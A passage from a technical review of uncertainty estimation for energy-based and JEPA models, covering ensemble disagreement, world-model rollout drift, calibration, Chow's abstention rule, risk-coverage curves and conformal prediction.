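| Adult (census records) | Accuracy | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.921 |
| Credit Card (loan defaults) | Accuracy | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| Credit Card (loan defaults) | F1 score | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.780 |
| Covertype (forest types) | Accuracy | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.746 |

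Discarding half of the cases nearly halves the error rate on the census records but does not help on the forest data. The credit card results are ambiguous because accuracy rises while the F1 score falls. This could happen if the discarded records included many of the customers who defaulted, since always predicting "no default" would then be right more often on the rest.

Gögl and Yau also compared Var-JEPA's uncertainty with that of other methods, including an ensemble of five classifiers trained on the same embeddings. On handwritten digits blended with varying amounts of random noise, Var-JEPA's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.949 with the amount of noise, compared with 0.444 for the ensemble. Although Var-JEPA's uncertainty tracked noise more closely, the ensemble's was better for deciding which images to discard because they were likely to be misclassified. The error rate on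 the remaining images, averaged over every possible share of discarded images, was 0.028 with the ensemble and 0.123 with Var-JEPA.

However, some of the ensemble's advantage must come from better predictions. On a simulated table, its average error rate was 0.011, against 0.209 for Var-JEPA. The plain network in the main experiment misclassified about 30% of these records. At that rate, even a perfect ranking of the records could not bring the average below 0.05, so the ensemble must have misclassified fewer of them.

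None of these inputs was out-of-distribution. The encoder had even trained on all the records, including those later used to test the classifiers, so the results do not show how its uncertainty behaves on new records from the same source.

### Normalized, but only over embeddings

VJEPA, Gaussian Joint Embeddings and S-JEPA define probabilities that add up to 1, unlike plain energies. But the total is over all possible embeddings, not all possible images, so two images with the same embedding still get the same probability. The densities also depend on the embedding's coordinates. Doubling every coordinate of a 256-dimensional embedding divides all the densities by 2^256, so we cannot compare the densities of two encoders.

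Var-JEPA is a partial exception because its decoders also define a density for the data themselves. Its loss is an upper bound on the negative log-density when all five terms have weight 1. In the census experiment, however, the weights on the reported terms ranged from 0.00001 to 1, so the loss was not such a bound. Even an exact density would have the weaknesses that led density models to assign higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs.

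A learned variance also mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. At a familiar intersection, the training data show cars turning both ways, and the network learns from the loss how large the spread is. If a kind of intersection is missing from the data, no example penalizes a wrong variance there, and the network could easily output a small one. Giakoumoglou and colleagues similarly distinguish a learned variance, which measures the ambiguity of the target, from an ensemble, which measures uncertainty that more data would reduce.

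In *VJEPA*, Huang compares drawing many samples from one model to using an ensemble, and presents sampling as the option that requires less computation. But the samples all come from the same learned distribution, so if that distribution is too narrow on an unfamiliar input, the samples will be too, however many are drawn.

### What disagreement adds

The members of an ensemble are networks that learn the same task, usually from different random starting weights. On familiar inputs, the training data push them toward similar predictions. On unfamiliar inputs, nothing forces them to agree. If we pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its predicted distribution, the variance of the result has two parts:

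total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part is the spread that the members expect in the outcome, an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. Here is an example with three members:

| Scene | Members' means | Each member's variance | Average variance | Variance of means | Total |
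|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fork | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| Unfamiliar road | −1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.677 |

An alarm based on disagreement between members would flag the unfamiliar road, even though each member is confident about it, whereas an alarm based on total variance would give the familiar fork a higher score.

The variance of the means measures epistemic uncertainty only if the means are different estimates of the same quantity. The mixture for the fork has one Gaussian at −1 and one at +1, so the variance of its means is 1, but both are real outcomes and more data would not bring the means closer together. The same applies to S-JEPA, whose variance over z is meant to reflect the different things a hidden region could contain.

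The members of an ensemble can also agree and be wrong, because they usually share their training data and architecture, and often the encoder. If that encoder discards information about ice on a road, every member receives the same embedding for an icy road as for a dry one, so they will all agree. Disagreement can still be valuable. In the robot simulations of Fang and colleagues, it provided most of the protection against errors in the model.

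### Errors that grow while disagreement shrinks

To predict many steps ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model, producing a rollout. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement still indicates errors in such rollouts. They used the recurrent state space model (RSSM), the world model of Dreamer, a method that trains a controller inside imagined rollouts. The RSSM compresses camera images into a latent state, predicts the next latent state from an action, and is trained partly by reconstructing the images.

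Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the RSSM, one with Gaussian and one with discrete latent variables, on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They trained each version five times per task. They then trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured disagreement by how much their predicted distributions differed.

The main experiment went as follows:

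1. From many rollouts, choose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as in-distribution and the ten with the highest as out-of-distribution.
2. From each, let the model imagine 50 steps without seeing any new images.
3. Read the predicted body positions from the latent states with an extra decoder.
4. Carry out the same actions in the simulator and measure how far the predicted positions are from the real ones.

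The error grew during rollouts from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from in-distribution states, but in the others it began high and quickly fell to the same low level. A check on disagreement late in the rollout would therefore have accepted predictions that were badly wrong.

Berger and colleagues used disagreement to choose the states, so the high disagreement at the start is not independent evidence that ensembles detect unfamiliar states. The later fall in disagreement is more informative because they measured the error separately in the simulator.

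Their explanation is that the model draws unfamiliar states toward regions it knows well. A simplified example shows how this would hide the error. Suppose the training states lie near 0, the real system stays at 8, and the model wrongly halves the state at each step:

| Step | Real state | Predicted state | Error | Disagreement about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
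| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

In this example, disagreement between the ensemble members equals the distance from the training data. By step 3 the members almost agree, and they may be right about what follows from a state of 1, but the system is not in that state. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, so it can be low even when the imagined state is wrong.

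The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, in which rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the most common paths. Berger and colleagues call this analysis qualitative. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble that works on measured positions and speeds instead of images. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and the high disagreement among its members provided a visible warning.

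The drift may also make plans look better than they are. The RSSM consistently predicted higher rewards in its imagined rollouts than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image before each one-step prediction. Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-known regions are often those where a trained controller performs well.

Keeping the highest disagreement from the whole rollout would preserve the early warning in the simplified example. It would not help with the rollouts from familiar states, where the error grew but disagreement did not. Shorter rollouts with frequent new images would limit both problems, but a planner could not look as far ahead.

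### Would the same happen in a JEPA?

Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from the way models based on variational autoencoders learn their latent dynamics, and they doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone would solve it. They did not test a JEPA, and their explanation may not apply to every JEPA. A plain JEPA has no decoder and no KL term that pulls its predictions and encoded observations together, so it may drift less, or in a different way.

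The variational extensions are closer to the RSSM. Var-JEPA has decoders and a KL term of this kind, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the RSSM as the closest structural precedent for S-JEPA's two networks for z. Adding a predicted distribution could therefore introduce the same weakness, although neither paper tests long rollouts.

The difference between uncertainty about one step and error over a whole rollout also applies to JEPA world models, because any latent world model that feeds its predictions back into itself can reach a familiar but wrong state. A JEPA's predictor also learns from familiar data, and this training does little to make its predictions correct when it starts from an unfamiliar embedding. The finding about rewards does not apply directly to a JEPA planner that minimizes distance to a goal embedding. The equivalent failure would be imagined paths that end closer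 to the goal than the real ones do.

Researchers could test this by running a JEPA world model for 50 steps, carrying out the same actions in a simulator, and encoding the resulting frames. They could then compare the disagreement at each step with the distance between the predicted embedding and the simulated frame's embedding. They would also need to compare physical positions, as Berger and colleagues did, because the embeddings could match even when the encoder has discarded the part of the scene that went wrong.

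## From energies to probabilities, and when to abstain

Energy, surprise and disagreement can rank inputs, but none of them is the probability that an answer is wrong. Some decisions about abstaining need that probability. Engineers can estimate it from held-out examples with known answers, as long as later inputs come from the same source. This corrects the scale of a score but doesn't improve how it ranks inputs. In several tests on image classifiers, the energy score was worse than softmax confidence at identifying wrong answers, even where it was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

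### Mapping an energy to a probability of error

The simplest map is logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling. Platt developed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. For an energy, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labeled examples that it did not see in training.
2. Record the energy E of each example and whether the answer was wrong.
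3. Find the numbers a and b for which the formula below gives these outcomes the highest likelihood.
4. Use the formula for new inputs.

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aE + b)))

Suppose the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = 5. An image with an energy of −10 then has a 4.7% probability of error, and one with an energy of −7 has 35%. These probabilities don't depend on the energies' arbitrary offset and scale, because the fit adjusts for both. If all the energies were 100 higher, b would be −75, and if they were three times as large, a would be a third of its old value.

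The formula assumes that the logarithm of the odds of an error changes linearly with the energy. This is true, for example, if the energies of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the energy rises. Suppose four groups of 100 examples, in order of increasing energy, have error rates of 2%, 6%, 4% and 15%. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns 5% to both. The result is a step function, which can approximate any rising curve but needs more data to fit than the formula's two parameters. It also assigns 15% to every energy above those in the data, whereas the logistic curve continues toward 100%. Unfamiliar inputs may well have energies in this range, where neither method has data to support its estimates.

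Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it is right 93% of the time and assigns 93% confidence to every image. Because that confidence never varies, it cannot help decide which images to abstain on. Converting scores to probabilities with an increasing function does not fix a bad ranking either, because the inputs stay in the same order.

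A single map for all classes can also hide errors. Because of the class offsets that Gursoy and Mansard correct for, the same energy could mean a 2% risk for airplanes and a 20% risk for cats, but the map would assign both classes the average. Fitting one map per class would help, but each map would have far fewer examples to fit.

### Calibration under shift

A map from energies to probabilities that was fitted on familiar images may be wrong for altered ones. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment in which the calibration error of several methods grew as the test images became more corrupted. Two earlier methods tried to use energies to prevent this.

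*Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a "none of these" output to a classifier with K classes. The training data has no examples of this extra class, so the method generates them. At each training step, it uses Langevin dynamics to search for embeddings where the model gives "none of these" a low probability, and the loss then raises that probability. The usual classification loss lowers it on real training images. The K + 1 probabilities add up to 1, so a high probability of "none of these" means low confidence in every other class.

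On CIFAR-100, this reduced the calibration error from 19.1 to 1.08 percentage points, compared with 2.46 for JEM, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues then mixed the test images with images of house numbers and kept only answers with a confidence above 0.75. Of those answers, 32.7% were right, compared with 26.9% for an ordinary classifier. More than 75% would have been right if the confidences had been calibrated on this mixture, so good calibration on familiar images carried over only slightly.

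Kim and Kwon, in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, a conference paper of 2024, instead adjusted a finished classifier. They started from temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T chosen on held-out data. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the answer. Kim and Kwon choose a different T for each image:

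T = T₀ − θ₁ P_correct(E) + θ₂ P_incorrect(E)

T₀ is the ordinary temperature, and the two P's are bell curves, one fitted to the energies of right answers and the other to those of wrong answers. An energy typical of wrong answers therefore raises T and lowers the confidence. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for one type of network, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption.

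| Familiar data | No adjustment | Temperature scaling | Best other method in the comparison | Temperature set by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Part of the gain may come from extra data. Kim and Kwon tuned their method with 100 to 3,500 OOD images, which they counted as wrong answers. The formula also leaves the strangest inputs uncorrected. If an energy lies far from both bell curves, both P's are close to zero and T returns to T₀. The method hardly changed the ranking, with the AUROC for detecting textures with the CIFAR-100 model rising from 0.742 to 0.750.

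### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and handing a case to a person costs $5. If the probability of error is p, answering costs 100p dollars on average, so abstaining is cheaper whenever p is above 5%. In general, a system should abstain when the probability of error exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. This is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

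Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is wrong, which a ranking by energy does not provide. Suppose the energy ranks scans equally well at two hospitals. At the first, the 90% of scans with the lowest energies each have a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the rest have a 30% chance. At the second, the figures are 6% and 30%. By Chow's rule, the first hospital should let the system answer 90% of cases and the second should not use it at all.

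If each hospital instead has its radiologists re-read a fixed 10% of scans, the ranking is enough, and the cut-off can be set without labels. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) analyzes a similar problem for two-class decisions, where the system abstains on scores close to the boundary. The score there only has to rise with the true probability, although the proof also assumes that the probability is symmetric around the boundary.

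### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier is one that may abstain. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017. Moving the cut-off for answering from strict to lenient traces a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

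For example, suppose five answers, from lowest to highest energy, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates among the first one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last and average 0.13. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that a random ranking has the same expected risk at every coverage, which is 0.40 in this example. The area depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the score, so comparisons between scores should use the same classifier.

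A 5% limit on selective risk can allow answers that Chow's rule would reject at a 5% threshold. At the first hospital, answering every case meets the limit because the average risk is 3.9%, but a tenth of those answers each have a 30% chance of being wrong. Abstaining on that tenth, as Chow's rule would, reduces the average loss per case from 3.9 to 1.4.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a measure that takes the costs into account. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only if the probability of being right exceeds τ. Costs of 5 and 100 correspond to τ = 0.95. The average score is then

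coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

At the first hospital, this gives 0.011 for answering everything and 0.036 for answering 90%. At the second, answering those 90% gives −0.009, which is worse than never answering.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether combining several scores gives a better estimate of the probability of error. The classifier was right on 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images. A logistic map from the softmax confidence and the entropy of the class probabilities separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance from an image's embedding to the center of its predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.881. With cut-offs chosen to keep the risk below 5% (with the kind of guarantee covered in the next section), the classifier answered 84.8% of images using entropy alone and 80.6% using all three scores combined.

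Extra information should not hurt in principle, but the fit had only 76 wrong answers to learn from, and it maximized the likelihood of the outcomes rather than how well they were ranked. The experiment used one training run and did not include shifted images or the energy score.

### When an alarm is worth its cost

Chow's rule also applies to OOD alarms, but whether to abstain then depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 33% of OOD ones, as the energy score of Liu and colleagues does on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. It raises 495 alarms for the 9,900 familiar inputs and 67 for the 100 OOD ones. Only 12% of the 562 alarms are correct, and the detector still accepts 33 OOD inputs.

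Whether that is good enough depends on the costs. Assume for simplicity that the classifier is always right on familiar inputs and always wrong on OOD ones. With the costs above, abstaining at every alarm costs 2,810 and prevents errors that would have cost 6,700. If only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, there are about 506 alarms, about 7 of them correct. Abstaining then costs about 2,530 and prevents errors that would have cost about 670, so the operator should ignore the alarm. Abstaining breaks even when about 0.4% of inputs are OOD.

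A map from energies to probabilities therefore depends on the mix of inputs used to fit it. If OOD inputs become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the odds of an error at each energy fall about tenfold. Subtracting log 10, about 2.3, from b corrects a logistic map for this change, but only if the new share of OOD inputs is known. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that practitioners have little knowledge of this share, although they can choose how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

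### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input's familiarity does not determine how easy it is to classify. A photograph from the usual source may show an animal that could be a cat or a dog, and a scan from a new machine may show an obvious fracture.

The energy score is particularly likely to miss inputs that are familiar but hard to classify because, for a given top logit, the energy is lower when the classifier is less sure. A system that abstains at high energies would accept an answer with logits of 10, 10 and 10 before one with logits of 10, 2 and 1, even though the first has a two-in-three chance of being wrong if the softmax probabilities are accurate. Softmax confidence is 0.33 for the first and nearly 1 for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

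Xia and Bouganis measured this effect on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes. They compared the images it classified correctly with the familiar images it misclassified and with nine sets of OOD images. The last two columns give the share accepted when the cut-off accepts 95% of the correctly classified images.

| What the score should reject | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | Accepted, softmax | Accepted, energy |
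|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar images | 0.904 | 0.821 | 52% | 70% |
| OOD images (average) | 0.910 | 0.921 | 43% | 35% |

The energy is slightly better at detecting OOD images and much worse at detecting mistakes. This is partly because the usual test of OOD detection treats all familiar images alike. A score can therefore improve on the test by giving misclassified images the same values as correctly classified ones, but abstention requires a score to separate the two. Xia and Bouganis found that this explained the energy's whole advantage in OOD detection on wildlife photographs.

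Kim and Kwon argue that energy separates right from wrong answers better than confidence does, but their evidence is histograms for one CIFAR-10 network. The AUROCs of Xia and Bouganis, averaged over five training runs, are stronger evidence. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found plain softmax confidence to be the best method overall in a large comparison covering several sources of failure. For medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat it, and that neither OOD detection nor calibration reliably indicates how well a score finds misclassified images.

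### Combining two scores

Xia and Bouganis therefore keep softmax confidence as the main score and let a second one intervene only when it is very unusual. They multiply the doubt, which is 1 minus the confidence, by

1 + exp(−(S − m + 3s)/s)

Here S is the second score, such as the size of the embedding, and m and s are its mean and standard deviation on familiar images. For an image with 90% confidence and an average S, the factor is 1.05 and the doubt stays near 0.1. If S is five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4 and the doubt rises to 0.84. The share of OOD images accepted fell from 43% to 35% when the second score measured how much of the embedding lies outside the directions common in familiar data. The combined score still detected mistakes almost as well as confidence alone.

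Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, instead used two separate cut-offs, so that the system answers only if an image passes both. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve on mixtures of familiar and OOD images, counting every answer to an OOD image as an error.

| Familiar data | OOD images | Softmax | Energy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.241 | 0.356 | 0.241 |
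| ImageNet | Less similar | 0.098 | 0.214 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.203 | 0.206 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100 | Less similar | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.342 |

On ImageNet, abstaining by energy is far worse than abstaining by confidence, and adding energy to confidence barely helps. The classifier there is a transformer, and the energy score also did badly on transformers in Gursoy and Mansard's tests. On CIFAR-100, energy helps with the less similar images.

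The last column is also optimistic. It uses the best pair of cut-offs for the test images at each coverage, so it can never be worse than one score alone. A more realistic test used cut-offs tuned on one kind of OOD image (CIFAR-10) and applied to another (handwritten digits). It combined confidence with ReAct, a variant of energy that caps unusually large activations. The F1 score for accepting only correct answers was 24.4 with confidence alone, 26.0 with both scores, and 31.9 with both when the cut-offs were tuned on the test images.

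On similar images, better training helped more than a second score did. Stronger data augmentation, averaged weights and other changes lowered the area for softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.202 to 0.173 on similar images and from 0.368 to 0.314 on less similar ones. They also raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for some of the improvement.

### Energy scores for language models

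A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary, so it produces logits at every step. The simplest energy for an answer is the classifier's energy score averaged over the answer's tokens. *D²HScore* (2025) uses this average as a baseline for detecting false statements.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for cases in which a model repeats the same mistake. A common method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. When all the answers agree, the entropy is zero, which suggests the answer is reliable, but in some of the data nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong. *Semantic Energy* keeps the groups but gives each token an energy equal to minus its logit. It averages these energies over the tokens of each answer,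 adds up the averages within a group, and divides by the total number of samples.

Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 across two models and two sets of questions, and semantic energy did so with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. When all the samples agreed, entropy could do no better than chance (0.5), while energy reached 0.59 to 0.67. This is an improvement but still a weak basis for abstaining, because a cut-off that accepted 95% of the right unanimous answers also accepted 80% to 88% of the wrong ones.

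The score also depends on the logits' offset, which training does not determine. Suppose each of five sampled answers has an average energy of −20. A group of all five scores −20 and a group of four scores −16, so more agreement looks more reliable. If we subtract 30 from every logit, the model gives the same probabilities, but each energy becomes +10. The groups now score 10 and 8, so more agreement looks less reliable. The results suggest that the offsets of these two models were harmless or even informative, but another model's offset may not be.

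*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses and computes both the raw-logit energy and the normalized log-probability to check whether its conclusions depend on which score is used. It does not test abstention, but the same comparison would be an easy test for an abstention system. To apply Chow's rule, an operator would still have to use questions with known answers to fit a map from the chosen score to the probability of error.

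## Conformal methods: error rates from unnormalized scores

Conformal methods turn any score, including an unnormalized energy, into a decision with a known error rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered them in the 1990s. These methods require held-out familiar examples and the assumption that future inputs come from the same source. The guarantee limits either the rate of false alarms or the share of cases in which a set of candidate labels misses the right one. It does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs get past the check, and it weakens or disappears when the data change.

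### Why ranks are enough

Suppose an engineer computes a trained model's energy on 99 familiar images not used in training, and then on a new familiar image. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order (as with independent draws from one source), the new image's energy is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. Ignoring ties, it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, which is the same as not exceeding the 95th smallest of the first 99 energies. An alarm that goes off above that value therefore has a false alarm rate of 5%.

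Split conformal prediction keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. With n calibration scores and an error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof that a new familiar input falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 18 scores and an error rate of 5%, k is 19, but there is no 19th score, so the threshold is infinite and no input is ever flagged. A 5% rate needs at least 19 calibration scores, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

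The argument uses only the order of the scores. Adding log Z to every energy, tripling every energy or replacing E with exp(E) preserves that order, so the threshold changes with the energies and the same images set off the alarm. The engineer therefore doesn't need to compute the partition function or give the energies meaningful units.

An offset that differs between images, like the one that classifier training leaves undetermined, changes the order of their scores. The false alarm rate stays at 5% because the new image gets its offset in the same way as the calibration images, but the alarm may flag the wrong images.

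The model must not have been trained on the calibration images. Training tends to lower the energies of training images, so a threshold computed from them would be too low and would cause more false alarms than the guaranteed rate allows.

### Sets of labels and p-values for outliers

The method can also let a classifier return a set of labels instead of a single answer. The engineer computes a score for each calibration image paired with its right label, finds the threshold as before, and gives a new image every label that scores no higher than the threshold. With an error rate of 5%, the set contains the right label at least 95% of the time. If three labels have energies of 1, 2 and 4 and the threshold is 2.5, the set contains the first two. A system could answer when the set has one label and refer the other cases for review.

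The score can come from a network's embeddings instead of the classifier's outputs. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, describes scores computed at several layers of a network, such as the distance from an image's embedding to the average embedding of a class. An engineer could compute the same distances from a JEPA's embeddings.

The other use is to test whether an input is an outlier. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a p-value that, for energies, is

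p = (1 + number of calibration energies at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 99 calibration energies are at least as high as the new input's, p is 0.04. A familiar input has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, so an alarm at that level is the same as the threshold alarm above. The p-value is not the probability that the input is familiar, which also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

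The same formula works for a JEPA's surprise scores, but the calibration scores should come from separate videos. Neighboring frames of one video resemble each other, so 99 frames from a single drive are not exchangeable with a frame from another drive.

### A valid score can be useless

Conformal p-values are valid even if the score is a random number unrelated to the input. The alarm then goes off for 5% of familiar inputs, but also for only 5% of unfamiliar ones. Label sets built from random scores contain the right label 95% of the time because they include about 950 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Reversing a useful score makes it worse than a random one at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the false alarm rate is still 5%.

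This also happens with real detectors. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) computed conformal p-values for image classifiers trained with artificial outliers. They computed one p-value for each known class and kept the highest, so the detector flags an image only if it looks unusual for every class. With a training loss based on distances between embeddings, the AUROC was 0.989 on colored handwritten digits but exactly 0.50 on dog breeds. With an energy-based loss, it was 0.76 on the digits and 0.024 on the dogs.

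Karzanov and Detyniecki suspect that the calibration sets were too small. The dog dataset had only 1,394 training images, while the digits had about 600 calibration images per class. If a class has fewer than 19 calibration images, its p-value can never be as low as 0.05. Because the method keeps the highest p-value, one such class means that no image can be flagged at that level. Small calibration sets also produce many tied p-values, which pull the AUROC toward 0.5. This could explain the AUROC of 0.50, but probably not the 0.024, which means that the ranking was almost completely reversed.

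### Scaling the score by the energy

Label sets are most useful if they are small for easy images and large for hard ones. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, try to achieve this by multiplying an existing score S by a factor that depends on the classifier's energy score:

S′(x, y) = S(x, y) × (1/β) log(1 + exp(−βE(x)))

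They set β to 1. The factor is always positive, and for strongly negative energies it nearly equals −E(x). Low energy therefore raises every label's score, so fewer labels stay below the threshold.

One of the scores they scale is APS (adaptive prediction sets). A label's APS score is the total probability of all labels the classifier considers more likely, plus a random fraction of the label's own probability. In one of the paper's examples, two CIFAR-100 images have almost the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.998, but energies of −32.49 and −14.08. The classifier is right about the first image but ranks the correct label for the second 27th. If the threshold for the scaled score is 30, dividing it by each image's scaling factor gives a limit on the original score of 0.92 for the first image and 2.13 for the second. An APS score never exceeds 1, so the second image's prediction set contains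 all 100 labels.

Scaling the scores preserves coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, because the calibration images and the new image go through the same formula. The scaled scores therefore remain exchangeable, and the engineer only has to recompute the threshold. Any other positive factor computed from the image would also preserve coverage. Akhavan Attar and colleagues justify their choice of factor by treating the energy as a measure of input density. That argument has the gap described earlier, but coverage does not depend on it.

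The set sizes do depend on the energy's arbitrary offset. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes the two factors to about 132 and 114. These are nearly equal, so most of the adjustment disappears.

The table gives average set sizes on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. SAPS is a variant of APS that uses only the highest probability and each label's rank.

| Allowed error rate | APS | APS with energy | SAPS | SAPS with energy |
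|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| 5% | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| 2.5% | 11.72 | 10.11 | 9.75 | 8.50 |
| 1% | 39.08 | 32.93 | 35.97 | 30.24 |

Coverage was on target in every case. Using the energy made little difference to set size at error rates of 5% and 10%, but at 1% it shrank the sets by about 16%. The gain was larger for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with unequal class sizes, where APS sets at a 5% error rate shrank from 17.2 labels to 13.3.

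Akhavan Attar and colleagues also gave photographs of scenes to a CIFAR-100 classifier. None of its labels is right for these images, so coverage can't be measured, but a large set could serve as a warning. At a 10% error rate, using the energy raised the average size of the APS sets for scenes from 6.2 labels to 86.8, while the average for familiar images stayed at 3.2. The limit on the APS score was probably above 1 for most scenes, as in the example. With SAPS, which adds 0.2 to the score for each further rank, the average for scenes rose only from 3.8 to 5.6, compared with 2.9 for familiar images. These averages don't show how many scenes still got a set of one or two labels, which is the dangerous case.

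### A guarantee that holds on average

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all familiar inputs, and the rate can be much higher for some groups. If 10% of a camera's frames come from night driving, an alarm that goes off on half of the night frames and no day frames has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, but the operator would probably switch it off at night.

The ImageNet results at a 1% error rate show the same for label sets. In tests on 20,000 images, coverage was practically 100% for images whose correct label was among the classifier's top ten. It was 76% when the correct label ranked between 11th and 100th, and zero for the 66 images where it ranked lower, since a set of about 38 likely labels cannot contain one ranked below 100th. Scaling by energy enlarged the sets for these images by less than one label on average and did not change their coverage, so nearly all of the benefit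 was in smaller sets for easy images.

The usual fix is to calibrate each group separately, with one threshold for day and one for night, or one for each class. This guarantees the error rate within each group, but it requires choosing the groups in advance and having enough calibration data for each. The guarantee cannot be extended to single inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for numerical predictions, any method that guarantees coverage at every input for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length.

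### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An engineer normally has only one, and the threshold it gives may be too low or too high. With continuous scores, the long-run share of familiar inputs that the alarm accepts follows a known distribution. For 99 calibration scores and a 5% error rate, this is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one engineer in ten would get a long-run false alarm rate above 8%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

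Low target error rates require much more calibration data, because the relative spread of the true error rate depends on the number of calibration scores times the target rate. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 scores, an alarm set to a 1% false-alarm rate could quite possibly have a true rate above 1.5%.

They therefore propose raising the p-values enough that the bound holds at all thresholds at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 scores, one version of this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to about 0.005. The correction also makes the alarm miss more outliers.

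### Many tests at once

Testing more inputs produces more false alarms, and when unfamiliar inputs are rare, a large share of the alarms can be false, as in the earlier camera example. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. For 1,000 scans and a limit of 10%, it sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.0001 × k. It then flags the k scans with the smallest p-values.

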